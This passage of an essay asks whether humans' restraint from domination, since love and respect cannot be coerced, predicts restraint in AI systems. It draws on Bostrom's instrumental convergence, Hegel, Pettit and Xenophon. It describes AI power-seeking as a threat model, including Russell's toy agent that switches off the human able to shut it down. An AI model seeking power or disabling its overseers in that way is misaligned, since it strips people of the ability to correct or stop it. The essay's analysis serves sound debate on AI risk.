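# Human goals that power over others cannot satisfy, and whether AI goals would be like them

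## The argument from human restraint

Those who expect advanced AI systems to seek power over people usually argue that money, equipment, influence and continued existence help with almost any project, so a capable agent will pursue them whatever its project is. A common reply is that plenty of clever people have large ambitions, yet very few try to rule the world. One explanation for this restraint is that many people want things they cannot get by force, such as being good at something difficult, or love and respect from people who were free to withhold them. If this explanation is right, human restraint is evidence about how AI systems would behave only to the extent that they have goals of the same sort.

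### Why power looks useful to almost anyone

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals. Their example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, since plastic is useful but hardly anybody loves making it. They then describe three odd, unrelated terminal goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, because they can make computers, artificial diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button.

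*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. Someone saving for a bakery and someone saving for a trip round the world both want a pay rise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" ("final" here means terminal), and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources.

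Bostrom's list does not include power over other people as a separate item. *Power* in the general sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, so a person with savings and a free afternoon has more of it than a person with neither. Power over people is the ability to decide what they do, as a manager does when she writes the work schedule. Everything on the list adds to power in the general sense, and power over people enters indirectly. Bostrom remarks that human beings might threaten an agent's plans and certainly consist of physical resources, so an agent that cares only about digits of pi could have either reason to deal with them. He adds that such an agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits, and turn on them once it did not.

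### The clever people who do not try

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski described a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met and who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski thought that assuming any intelligent agent will want to improve itself and conquer the galaxy takes far too much for granted about motivation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued more generally that intelligence provides means but not ends, and that it no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. They added that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. They gave no figures for this, and any would be hard to get because there is no record of people who would like to rule the world but correctly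 judge that they would fail.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied to them in an online exchange transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that an agent can seek power without any drive to do so. He described a toy model in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred, ambition or fear of death. Zador objected that in reality attacking people invites retaliation. LeCun thought that any sane designer would put safeguards into the objective. He also thought that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary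 animals such as orangutans would show domination behaviour too.

Those objections concern how often Russell's model would describe a real machine. They do not refute his logical point that an agent with no lust for power might still seek it. But that point makes the human case more puzzling, because nothing in the model is specific to machines. Other people can interrupt a surgeon, obstruct a novelist or turn down a suitor, so all three have some reason to want control over those people, yet hardly any surgeons, novelists or suitors try to get it.

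People may show restraint for several reasons, including weakness, scruples and being easily satisfied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, favoured the last explanation in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that humans are not maximizers, and that AI systems are unlikely to share their limited ambitions by default, because maximization is easier to specify than laziness and nobody profits from building a lazy AI. Being easily satisfied may well explain the roommate's restraint, but it fits less well with restrained people who want a great deal. For them, the kind of thing they want may matter more than the amount.

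### The argument in premises

The argument needs three more terms. A *free response* is love, respect, friendship or approval given by someone who could have withheld it without penalty, as when a colleague agrees to lunch but could have safely said no. A *relational goal* is a terminal goal that consists partly in another's free response, such as wanting a neighbour for a friend. *Domination* is power over people that rests on force or threat and that they cannot effectively refuse. It can be brief, as when a mugger robs someone.

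1. Many human terminal goals depend on other people's free responses or on one's own skill.
2. Domination does not supply free responses, and it does not supply skill.
3. So the rarity of attempts at domination among capable people reflects, at least in part, what people want.
4. So that rarity predicts restraint in an AI system only if the system wants things of a similar kind.

The third line is an inference to an explanation, so someone could accept both premises and still think that fear of prison fully explains people's restraint. The word "many" also needs care, because people want warmth, food and safety for their children too, and power serves those wants well. The argument requires that free responses and skill weigh heavily among the things capable people care about.

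The record of human restraint would be mildly reassuring if an AI system wanted friends, but close to irrelevant if it wanted diamonds. Bostrom expected AI goals to be more like wanting diamonds. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation or loyalty, and he thought it would be easier to build one with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. But he allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that human's motives.

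Bostrom himself notes that people gather far more than they need, much of it for social ends such as status, mates, friends and influence. A contributor to the forum thread *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, who has run several companies, likewise thinks that people want money and power mostly for other things, including the admiration and love of others. This complicates the argument, because relational goals can drive acquisition as well as restrain it. The second premise still holds if we distinguish wealth from domination, since a rich person can invite guests to dinner and leave them free to decline.

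Bostrom also warned against inferring from his observation that a superintelligence without social competitors would be content with modest resources. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy to pursue almost any goal, and collecting more would take less and less effort.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's statement joins two claims that need separate support, and that the case for AI catastrophe needs a further one. He names them as follows:

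- Goal Realization: there are several values whose attainment would increase the chances of an agent realizing its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

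Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Pursuit also comes in degrees. He very much hopes for his monthly pay, but far fewer people go as far as robbing banks, and very few seek total control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing".

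This account of restraint differs from the one in the numbered premises. In the bank case, power would serve Thorstad's goal, since he could spend stolen money like any other, but his other values stop him from using that power. Suppose instead that he wanted the bank clerk's friendship. Pointing a gun at her would not get it, even if he had no conscience, so Goal Realization itself fails for that goal and that kind of power. The difference matters for AI because a large enough prize could outweigh an AI's scruples, but would not make power any more useful for a goal it cannot achieve.

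Still, exceptions of this sort do not refute Goal Realization, which is a claim about a wide range of goals, not all of them. Most items on Bostrom's list are also useful for relational goals. Staying alive, having money and being well informed all help a woman who wants friends, but she has no use for control over the friendly response itself.

Whether an agent pursues a goal in an ordinary or a catastrophic way depends largely on how much it must give up to gain more power. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, sums up the alarming version of instrumental convergence as the idea that anyone who wishes to make an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. He thinks an innocuous goal would lead there only under extreme optimization pressure, which nobody has an economic reason to apply. He is responding to Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to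 make 32 paperclips, and which keeps gathering resources to recheck the count because each check makes it slightly more certain. But Bostrom specified that the agent continues so long as no alternative action has higher expected utility. Crawford in effect replies that any system worth building would have a better use for the resources. On that reading, they disagree mainly about whether gaining extra power would ever require almost no sacrifice, and Bostrom thinks it might because power could become easier to gain.

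### What "power will not get you that" can mean

People who say that power will not bring love may mean any of three things, and each has quite different consequences for AI.

The claim that power over others cannot satisfy some human goals may mean that power *cannot supply* the good being sought, because part of that good is something that force excludes. A chess player who orders his opponent to lose gets a checkmate but shows no skill, however much power he has. But this gives nobody a reason to avoid power, just as money's inability to buy a sense of humour gives nobody a reason to give their money away.

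They may mean that power *destroys* the good. Suppose two friends work together, and one becomes the other's boss and can now fire him. They still have lunch together, but he laughs at all her jokes, whether or not he finds them funny. This is a causal claim, so it can have exceptions. Slight or firmly limited power may do little damage. Where the claim holds, it gives an agent a positive reason to stay weak or to limit its own power.

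Or they may mean that power is *not needed*, because the good is easier to get without it. Cegłowski's roommate didn't need an army to play his game. But this holds only if the easier route exists and nobody interferes. Russell's coffee-fetching agent also needed very little, yet it pressed the button because a human might have switched it off. This claim is the weakest reason to expect restraint from a highly capable AI, because seizing control could be much easier for such a system than for a person.

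Forced friendship is not friendship, but it does not follow that an agent who wants friends would avoid power, or even that it would not bother to seek it. Confusing these claims makes the argument look stronger than it is.

### Love, rank and mastery

Force cannot fully satisfy the desire for love, rank or mastery, though the reasons differ. Love is the clearest example of a goal that depends on a relationship. The lover wants to be loved by someone who is free to refuse, and force removes that freedom.

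Rank is a *positional goal*, a terminal goal of standing higher than others on some scale, such as being the fastest runner in a club. High ranks are also *rivalrous goods*, meaning that the more one person has, the less is left for others. A person can gain rank without the losers' consent, and sometimes by force. People gain social rank either through *dominance*, when others fear them, or through *prestige*, when others freely defer to their skill or merit. A school bully gets to the front of the lunch queue by dominance. A neighbour whom the whole street consults about tomatoes has prestige, which she could not have gained by threats.

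Mastery of a skill does not depend on how other people respond, so coercing them cannot produce it. A tyrant who wants to play the piano well has to train his own hands. He can order people to applaud, but that does not improve his playing. His power helps only indirectly, by getting him a piano and the time to practise.

All of these differ from a *world-state goal*, which is met when the world is in a certain condition, however it got that way. Someone who only wants the kitchen clean gets what he wants whether his children cleaned it gladly or under threat. The diamond goal in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is of this kind, and force can serve it very well.

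An *approval signal* is a recorded sign of approval, such as a rating, that someone can produce without the approval it stands for. When one is involved, a world-state goal is easy to mistake for a relational one. Suppose one restaurant owner wants diners to like her food and another wants five-star ratings. They usually behave alike, but only the second could get everything she wants by threatening her customers.

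## Why forced love or respect is not what was wanted

A restaurant owner who wants diners to like her food has a practical reason not to threaten them, since frightened diners may praise the soup and still dislike it. A cleverer owner might find threats that really did change their tastes. But if she didn't want a liking that existed only because of a threat, those threats wouldn't get her what she wanted either.

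The *constitutive claim* is that freedom is part of what makes love, friendship and respect the goods they are. Similarly, a watch taken at knifepoint is not a gift, even though it keeps time as well as one given freely.

Many examples that seem to show that love or respect must be free show only that it must be sincere. A courtier who flatters a king he despises does not respect him, so the king lacks respect whether or not respect has to be free. In the harder cases, the love or respect is sincere but not free.

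### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The best-known argument for the claim comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, in a short passage of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) about a lord and his bondsman. The language is very abstract, but the argument can be set out in steps.

Hegel holds that a self-conscious being needs acknowledgment from another such being to exist as one. When two people meet, each is certain of his own independence, but this is still a private conviction, which Hegel calls "still without truth". Owning or eating things cannot confirm it, because things cannot acknowledge anyone. The other person can confirm it, but only by his own act, since "action from one side only would be useless".

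At first each man sees the other as just another object. To prove that he is more than an object, he has to show that he is not attached to staying alive, so he risks his life and tries to kill the other. If one of them dies, the fight was pointless, because the survivor wanted the other man to acknowledge him and a dead man can't.

A better outcome requires both men to live, and this happens when one finds that his life matters too much to lose and submits. He becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes the lord. The lord now enjoys the results of the bondsman's labour without having to work. He also has recognition, because the bondsman treats him as the one who counts. But Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The lord wanted an independent being to acknowledge him, but by winning he has made the other man dependent.

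Hegel thinks the bondsman has better prospects than the lord, whose enjoyments are fleeting. The bondsman has felt the fear of death in his whole being, and he spends his days shaping material things. He finds something of himself that lasts in the finished work, and so he comes to have a "mind of his own".

Hegel writes that the bondsman takes the master to be the essential reality, so the master has sincere deference and still lacks what he fought for. This makes the story a better test of the constitutive claim than a story about flatterers, who only pretend.

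It is less clear what is wrong with the bondsman's recognition. The lord may discount it because he looks down on the bondsman, or because the bondsman had no real choice. Suppose a Roman owns a learned Greek tutor and admires his taste in poetry more than anyone else's. If fear has led the tutor to teach himself to admire whatever his master writes, his praise is worth little, even though it is sincere and the master thinks highly of him. But free praise can also be worth little, as when a four-year-old says her father is the best singer in the world. The Roman wants praise from someone who knows about poetry and whose opinion isn't shaped by fear.

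Hegel's lord and bondsman may not represent two people. Some recent scholars read them as pure reason and the "inferior" faculties within a single self-consciousness, and others think the social scene only illustrates logical categories, according to Cambridge University Press's blog. The argument about recognition could still be good even if Hegel meant something else by it.

### Kojève's impasse

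Alexandre Kojève certainly read the passage as a story about people. He taught a seminar on Hegel's book in Paris in the 1930s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* credits him with seriously introducing Hegel into twentieth-century French philosophy. In the lectures, published in English as *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1969), he distinguishes desiring a thing from desiring another person's desire. Someone who desires another's desire wants to be what the other values: "I want him to 'recognize' my value as his value." Kojève thinks all distinctively human desire is ultimately a desire for this recognition, and that people become fully human by risking their lives for it.

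In Alexandre Kojève's account, as quoted in Patrick Riley's *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* (1981), the Master risks his life in a fight for recognition and wins. He has the pleasure of not working, but the only recognition he gets is from a slave whom he uses as a thing. Kojève concludes that "the Master never attains his end" and that mastery is "an existential impasse".

The Master seems to be at an impasse because none of his options reliably gets him the recognition he wants. If he kills the slave, nobody is left to recognise him. If he tightens his control, the slave becomes even more dependent, and that dependence was already the problem. If he frees the slave, the slave's recognition might then be worth having, but he would have to stop being a master, and the freed man might not respect him.

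Kojève's argument applies only to a master who wanted recognition. If the master fought because he hated farm work, he has what he wanted, and the argument gives him no reason for regret. Kojève would presumably answer that no human being fights for that alone, since he traces all human desire back to recognition. That is a sweeping claim, and it is hard to believe of people who raid their neighbours for grain in a famine. The constitutive claim does not depend on it, because it concerns only people who want love or respect.

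### Sartre's lover

Jean-Paul Sartre mentions the master and slave in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), and Chris Arthur (1983) thinks the remark probably reflects Kojève's lectures. Sartre's discussion of love in that book is similar. The lover wants to possess the beloved, but he wants neither a slave nor an automaton. If he wanted only devoted behaviour, an automaton would suit him perfectly, because it would never refuse or leave him. Sartre thinks a lover would feel cheapened if he came to believe that the beloved's passion was only the product of a psychological mechanism.

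In Hegel's story, the bondsman submitted because he feared for his life. Nobody has ever threatened the automaton, but the lover still rejects it because it has no will of its own and so cannot choose him.

In Sartre's account, the lover wants the beloved to choose him freely, but he also wants to be sure of her, so he would like her to bind herself freely so that she could not choose anyone else. She wants much the same from him. Since each tries to capture the other's freedom and keep their own, Sartre thinks this kind of love defeats itself.

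He seems to ask for more freedom than most lovers do. All love has causes. A woman may love a man partly because he shares her sense of humour, or because he reminds her of a favourite uncle, and he can hear this without feeling that he has married a machine. He would mind much more if her devotion came from a threat, because the same threat would have worked for any man who made it. How far wanting free love conflicts with wanting to be sure of it depends largely on what sort of security the lover wants.

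### Care that would outlast the pressure

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave an account of this security in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), and restated and defended it in *Restating the claims* (2018). He begins with what he calls thin benefits, the things one person actually does for another. Lovers provide care, friends provide favour, honest people tell the truth, and respectful people refrain from interfering. These benefits amount to love, friendship, honesty or respect only if people provide them *robustly*, meaning that they would also have provided them if circumstances had been different.

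In the case of love, the condition is roughly that Anna loves Ben only if she cares for him as things are and would also care for him in any variation on the circumstances in which:

- Ben's needs still give her reasons of love to respond to;
- nothing more important overrides those reasons, such as a danger to someone else's life; and
- she is still capable of acting on them.

Pettit takes an example from Oscar Wilde's comedy *The Importance of Being Earnest*, in which a young woman is determined to marry a man named Ernest, but her suitor's name is Jack. If she loves him, she would care for him despite disliking his name.

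Pettit writes that someone who loves you must provide care even in some situations where they are "not inclined, or not pressured, to provide it". Forced care does not meet this condition. If a wife nurses her husband only because she is afraid of him, her care lasts only as long as her fear, so he does not have her love.

A tyrant would not get the love he wanted even if his grip were so firm that the fear would never lift. Pettit explains why by distinguishing between making a benefit probable and making it secure. People are content to reduce the probability of a natural danger, which is why they get vaccinated. When a danger comes from another person's will, Pettit argues, it makes sense to care about what that person would do even in situations that will almost certainly never arise. The tyrant may be 99.99 per cent certain that his wife will go on bringing him breakfast. But if he wanted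 love, he also wanted it to be true that she would care for him if he lost his power, and his certainty about breakfast does not assure him of that.

Pettit thinks that love can be robust even though the person who loves is free to stop. On his view, someone acting out of love does not keep calculating whether the relationship still benefits them. But he also calls the disposition to love "discretionary", meaning that people can drop it with impunity, and he does not require it to be very stable over time. So Sartre's lover can have a good part of what he wants, a beloved who is not weighing up alternatives and who is free to leave, but he cannot also have a guarantee that she will never leave.

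The philosopher Paul Hurley, in his review of Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good*, doubts that robustness captures what people value in friendship. He imagines a stranger who, after permanent conditioning like that in *A Clockwork Orange*, favours him even more reliably than his friends do. Hurley might well value the favour, but he would not think he had gained a friend. Pettit can partly agree, since he allows that love involves much more than a disposition to provide care. *On Love's Robustness* (2018) goes further, arguing that robust care is neither sufficient nor necessary for love. A man may plausibly love his wife now even if his love would not survive her converting to another religion. But the constitutive claim requires only that love not depend on a threat, not that it survive every change.

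Pettit uses "respect" to mean restraint. In his sense, people respect you when they do not interfere with your basic liberties, such as speech and movement, and he thinks the law should require this of them. He also wants people to be respectful by disposition, but he grants that someone could be free from interference even among people who resented having to leave her alone. So force, at least in the form of policing, can supply much of what Pettit means by respect. But a novelist who wants the respect of other novelists wants them to think highly of her books, which the law cannot make them do.

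### Power that the recipient does not use

Pettit also discusses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law lets Torvald decide what Nora reads, what she wears and whom she sees. Pettit holds that Torvald dominates her even if he is devoted to her and lets her do as she likes, because she still acts only with his permission.

This is a good account of what Nora lacks, but it does not show that Torvald lacks her love. Husbands held such powers in many countries for centuries, and presumably some of their wives loved them. A better test is whether Nora would still love him if the law changed and she could leave on equal terms. If she would, her love never depended on his power, and he has what he wanted from her.

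A lover can also make threats without the law's help. The philosopher Federica Gregoratto, whose criticism Pettit largely accepts, gives the example "be sweet or I will withdraw my care". Such threats make it harder to say what counts as a penalty. Most people drift away from a friend who never returns their calls, so if the prospect of losing a friendship always counted as a penalty, no friendship would be free. That prospect starts to look like a penalty when one person needs the relationship too much to risk losing it, as when a woman with no money and no other friends stays sweet to keep her home. Many cases fall in between, so the line between free and forced affection is probably not sharp.

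### Goods that escape whoever aims at them

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, describes another way effort can fail. Some states, he writes, "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". He calls them *states that are essentially by-products*, which is also the title of a chapter in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). His example there is spontaneity. A man who resolves to be spontaneous at eight o'clock has already failed, because trying to be spontaneous prevents him from being so. Elster thinks such attempts are very common, and calls them "excess of will".

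Elster's point differs from Hegel's, although the lord also fails to get something by trying too hard for it. Elster's would-be spontaneous man fails because of his own aim, whereas the lord fails because of what he has done to somebody else. Either obstacle can occur without the other. Suppose a rich uncle secretly threatens a neighbour into befriending his lonely nephew. The nephew was not trying to bring anything about, so Elster's obstacle is absent, but the neighbour is still not his friend. A host who spends the whole evening trying to be spontaneous also fails, although he coerces nobody.

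Love does not seem to be essentially a by-product. Suitors write letters, learn to dance and move to other cities to win someone's love, and some of them succeed. A suitor who is visibly following a plan may put off the person he is courting, but a better plan could still work. Elster's point, where it applies, counts against every means of pursuing something directly, while the constitutive claim counts only against force and not against charm, patience or good letters.

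### Babies, rivals and would-be gods

Much family affection does not fit the definition of a free response. Babies do not choose their parents and cannot refuse them. Many mothers could not decide to stop loving a child, and children do not think less of a mother's love when they learn that she cannot help it. Pettit says that love and friendship belong to relationships that people enter voluntarily, "at least ideally", but this describes spouses much better than it describes parents and children.

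A parent's love need not be optional to be what a child wants, but it must not depend on a penalty. If a father visits every Saturday only because a court would fine him for staying away, his daughter gets the visits but still lacks something she wanted.

A baby's attachment is an exception. Parents have almost total power over their baby, it becomes attached to them partly because it depends on them, and they are delighted. They have not threatened it, but its attachment is about as unfree as affection can be. Small children sometimes cling even to a parent who frightens them, so someone who wanted only this kind of attachment might get it while ruling by fear.

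Respect for obvious merit is unfree in another way. Suppose a mathematician publishes a proof and her bitterest rival checks it, hoping to find a mistake. He finds none and admires the proof. He could keep his admiration to himself, but he can't help feeling it. His respect is probably the best she will ever get, so respect can be valuable even when people can't choose whether to give it.

The rival's admiration is valuable because it depends on the quality of the proof. He would not have admired a botched one. An assistant who needs her good opinion to keep his job might have praised the proof whether it was good or botched. Even if fear had taught him to really admire everything she wrote, she could learn nothing about the proof from his admiration. Esteem should vary with the merits of the work, while love should survive many changes in the person loved. But if either one depends on a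 threat, it is worth little to someone who wanted esteem or love.

Some people want neither love nor respect. Hegel writes that the lord enjoys the products of the bondsman's work "without qualification and without reserve". A lord who wants only to have his dinner cooked and his orders carried out gets what he wants, even if the cook hates him. Obedience is a goal about other people, but it is not a relational goal, because obedience given under threat satisfies it.

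Worship is less simple because a ruler can want different things from it. If he wants only kneeling, hymns and statues, force can produce them. If he wants people to revere him because they have seen how great he is, he is in the mathematician's position, and fear will not give him that. But he might want sincere reverence and not care how it came about. Hegel's bondsman gives his lord something like this. Such a ruler may be vain or foolish, but he is not confused about what he wants, and the constitutive claim gives him no reason to think that force has failed to get it.

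Some people enjoy the submission itself. A school bully may take a boy's lunch money because the boy does not want to give it, and lose interest if the boy offers it freely. Some bullies may really crave recognition and misunderstand themselves, as one could argue following Kojève, but neither Hegel's story nor Kojève's argument shows that this is true of all of them.

### The form of the claim that survives

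On a strict reading, the constitutive claim is that love or respect counts only if the people who give it could have withheld it at will and the person who receives it had no power over them. That is false, because it would exclude the mother's love, the rival's admiration and quite possibly Nora's affection for Torvald.

A narrower claim holds up much better. Suppose someone wants another person to love, befriend or esteem him out of their own regard for him or for what he has done. Then a response that exists only because of force or threat is not what he wants, even if it has become sincere and he can be certain of keeping it.

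The narrower claim covers romantic love, friendship, the esteem of peers, and the approval the restaurant owner hoped for. It also covers the love children want from their parents, although that love need not be a choice. It does not cover a baby's attachment, being left in peace, having one's orders obeyed, reverence regardless of its source, or the pleasure of making people submit. It also does not imply that Torvald must give up his legal powers to have Nora's love, as long as her love does not depend on them. Whether her affection would survive years of living under those powers is a causal question, which the constitutive claim does not settle.

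## How power changes what others give and what the powerful can believe

Nora might love Torvald for himself, and he might still have no way of knowing it, because he decides what she reads and whom she sees, which gives her good reason to be affectionate whether or not she loves him. His power may also wear her love down over the years. Either effect could occur without the other. Both are causal, so they could occur even if the constitutive claim, that love must be free to be worth having, were false.

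### Hiero's complaint

Xenophon, an Athenian pupil of Socrates who died in 354 BC, set out the first problem fully in *Hiero*. It is an imaginary conversation between Hiero, the despot of Syracuse, and the visiting poet Simonides.

Simonides asks the tyrant Hiero, who was once a private citizen, how the two lives compare. He assumes that tyrants live better, because everybody praises whatever they do and nobody insults them to their faces. Hiero answers that silence is no comfort when he knows the silent people think badly of him, and that he gets little joy from praise he suspects is flattery. Simonides concedes at once that the sweetest praise comes from people who are entirely free.

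Hiero is in love with Dailochus, whom people call the most beautiful, and says he would no more take his favours by force than injure himself, though he would enjoy robbing an enemy. This is close to the constitutive claim, but Hiero also complains that he can't know whether affection is real. Unlike an ordinary man, who knows that nothing compels the person he loves to be kind, a tyrant can't take each kindness as a sign of affection, because frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can. Hiero says that the people who plot against tyrants are most often those who made the greatest show of loving them.

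He thinks honours are no better. People stand up when he enters and step aside for him in the street, but they would do that for anyone they feared. They even give large presents to those they hate, especially when they are most afraid.

Hiero also admits that tyrants fear good people. The brave might fight for freedom, the wise might plot, and the public might prefer to follow the just. Once a tyrant has quietly got rid of them all, he has to rely on people who are dishonest, undisciplined or servile. So his fear affects who is around him as well as what they tell him.

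Xenophon invented this conversation, so it is not testimony about how tyrants feel. Even if the real Hiero had said all this, he would have had a motive for telling a clever visitor that tyranny is miserable. Simonides seems to suspect such a motive, because he asks why no tyrant ever resigns. Hiero replies that he could never repay everyone he has robbed, or make amends to those he has imprisoned and killed. If that is right, a tyrant's refusal to resign is only weak evidence that he enjoys power.

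### What a profession of love is worth

Hiero's complaint about knowledge can be put in numbers. Suppose a ruler has 200 courtiers, 100 of whom sincerely care for him. If he makes no threats, 90 of those 100 tell him they love him, and so do 20 of the other 100, who hope for favours. The probability that a courtier who professes love is sincere is then 90/110, or about 82%.

Now suppose he punishes coldness. Of the sincere courtiers, 99% profess love, and so do 95% of the insincere. He hears 99 true professions and 95 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

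$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{profession})=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.51.$$

Before anyone spoke, he could already have put the chance at 50%. The professions have told him almost nothing.

This happens because the threat makes sincere and insincere people behave alike. Without the threat, sincere people are 4.5 times as likely as insincere people to profess love, but with it they are only 1.04 times as likely. Large rewards for flattery would have the same effect, so a rich, childless aunt who hasn't finished her will has the same problem as a tyrant.

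In this example, a hundred courtiers still care for the ruler, and nine more of them say so than before. But he can no longer tell who they are. Silence is still a sign of insincerity, since five of the six courtiers who now say nothing are insincere, but very few dare to be silent.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the political version of this problem the *dictator's dilemma*. A dictator wants to know who supports him, but his threats make it dangerous to admit opposition, so his opponents claim to be supporters. The more they fear him, the less he can learn from what they say. He could learn more by relaxing the threats, but then his opponents could organise more easily.

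Timur Kuran, also an economist, calls it *preference falsification* when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. This deceives other citizens as well as the ruler. If everyone who dislikes the government claps at the parade, each of them sees only people clapping and may think she is the only one pretending.

A ruler with a perfect lie detector would escape the dictator's dilemma, because he could identify his 100 sincere courtiers however harshly he treated them, as long as they still cared for him. So Hiero's complaint about knowledge depends on how well the powerful can read other people. The constitutive claim does not, because detecting a courtier's fear would not make him a friend.

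### Simonides' answer

Simonides thinks ruling makes it easier to be loved. He says a greeting, a compliment, a dinner invitation or a visit to a sickbed pleases people more when it comes from a ruler than from a neighbour. Hiero objects that rulers also have to collect money, punish wrongdoers and keep mercenaries, and that people hate them for it.

Xenophon has Simonides answer with practical advice. The ruler should leave punishment to others and hand out the prizes himself, as the magistrate does at Athenian choral contests, where someone else drills the singers. He should offer prizes for good farming, honest dealing and ideas that benefit the city. His mercenaries should protect everyone, not only him. He should spend his money on walls, temples and harbours rather than on his palace. He should not race chariots against private citizens, who will envy him if he wins and laugh at him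 if he loses. Simonides promises that if the ruler does all this, his people will adore him and look after him by choice.

Much of this is sensible, and some of the gratitude would surely be real. A shepherd whose flock is safe from raiders has a good reason to like the man who pays the guards. But Simonides never suggests that Hiero give up the power to punish. He says Hiero will still need his bodyguard, because some people behave worse the better others treat them. Delegating the punishments may change whom people blame, but cautious people still have the same reason to cheer Hiero, because he can still have them punished.

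So the advice might win Hiero love without helping him recognise it. The table uses the same rates of profession as the courtiers example and varies only the share of people in the circle who are sincere.

| Share of the circle that is sincere | Chance that a profession is sincere, without threats | Chance that a profession is sincere, under threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 21% |
| 50% | 82% | 51% |
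| 90% | 98% | 90% |

When people are under threat, hearing them say they love the ruler should hardly change his estimate of whether they do. A generous ruler can still be fairly confident that people love him if he has good reason to think his generosity makes them do so. But that confidence comes from what he knows about his own conduct, and he learns little from what people tell him. The tyrant who has got rid of the brave, the wise and the just is roughly in the position of the table's top row. Nearly all his remaining courtiers say they love him, and about four in five of those who say so are lying.

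### Whether Putin's popularity was real

Political scientists have tried to measure how many Russians only pretend to support Vladimir Putin. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, asks people every month whether they approve of him. In 2024, between 85 and 87% said they did, according to the news site IStories (2024). Some may have been afraid to say no.

A *list experiment* lets people answer a question without revealing their own views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, for example, three politicians, and each person reports how many they support, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list with Putin added. If the average answer is 1.1 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, then about 80% of people support Putin, because the random division makes support for the other three roughly equal in both groups.

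Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran a series of these experiments in early 2015. They estimated Putin's support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. If, for example, 88% of people claimed to support him and 80% really did, then 40% of non-supporters would have been hiding their opinion. Yet about 91% of the people who claimed to support him (80/88) would have been sincere, because sincere supporters were so common.

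The same political scientists repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and reported less certain results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. Taken at face value, the new lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. But the researchers also ran placebo experiments, in which the extra item on the list is one that people have little reason to lie about. If the list method gives too low a figure for that item as well, fear cannot be the explanation. The placebos indicated that the method itself was probably making the estimates too low, a flaw the researchers call *artificial deflation*. They could not be definitive, but on balance they thought the results were consistent with Putin being roughly as popular as the polls suggested. In a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, they stressed that his true support was considerably more uncertain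 than it had seemed in 2015.

This counts against Hiero's assumption that everyone he rules is his enemy. A ruler whom many people have reason to fear can apparently have a great deal of sincere support. But a list experiment would not help Hiero find out whether Dailochus is sincere, because it protects people by hiding who gave which answer. A ruler can use it only to estimate roughly how many supporters he has. Hiero's ministers also have much more to lose from a wrong answer than a stranger talking to a pollster does, so they may falsify their views much more.

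Sincere approval can also result partly from coercion. The Russian state controls the main television channels, and some viewers may sincerely approve of Putin because they have never heard a good case for anyone else. List experiments cannot detect this, since these viewers are not hiding their opinions. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) raises the further possibility that people in autocracies come to approve of a leader because they think others do. If so, approval that some people express out of fear could lead others who are not afraid to approve sincerely.

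### How the powerful explain favours

The courtiers example concerns what a ruler is entitled to believe. Experiments can test whether powerful people really are more suspicious. The psychologists Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky did this in five studies, reported in *How power corrupts relationships* (2012). In some, they gave participants power through a role in a hierarchy. In others, they used priming, which means exposing people to words connected with power in the hope of putting them in a powerful frame of mind. Some participants recalled a past favour and others imagined a future one.

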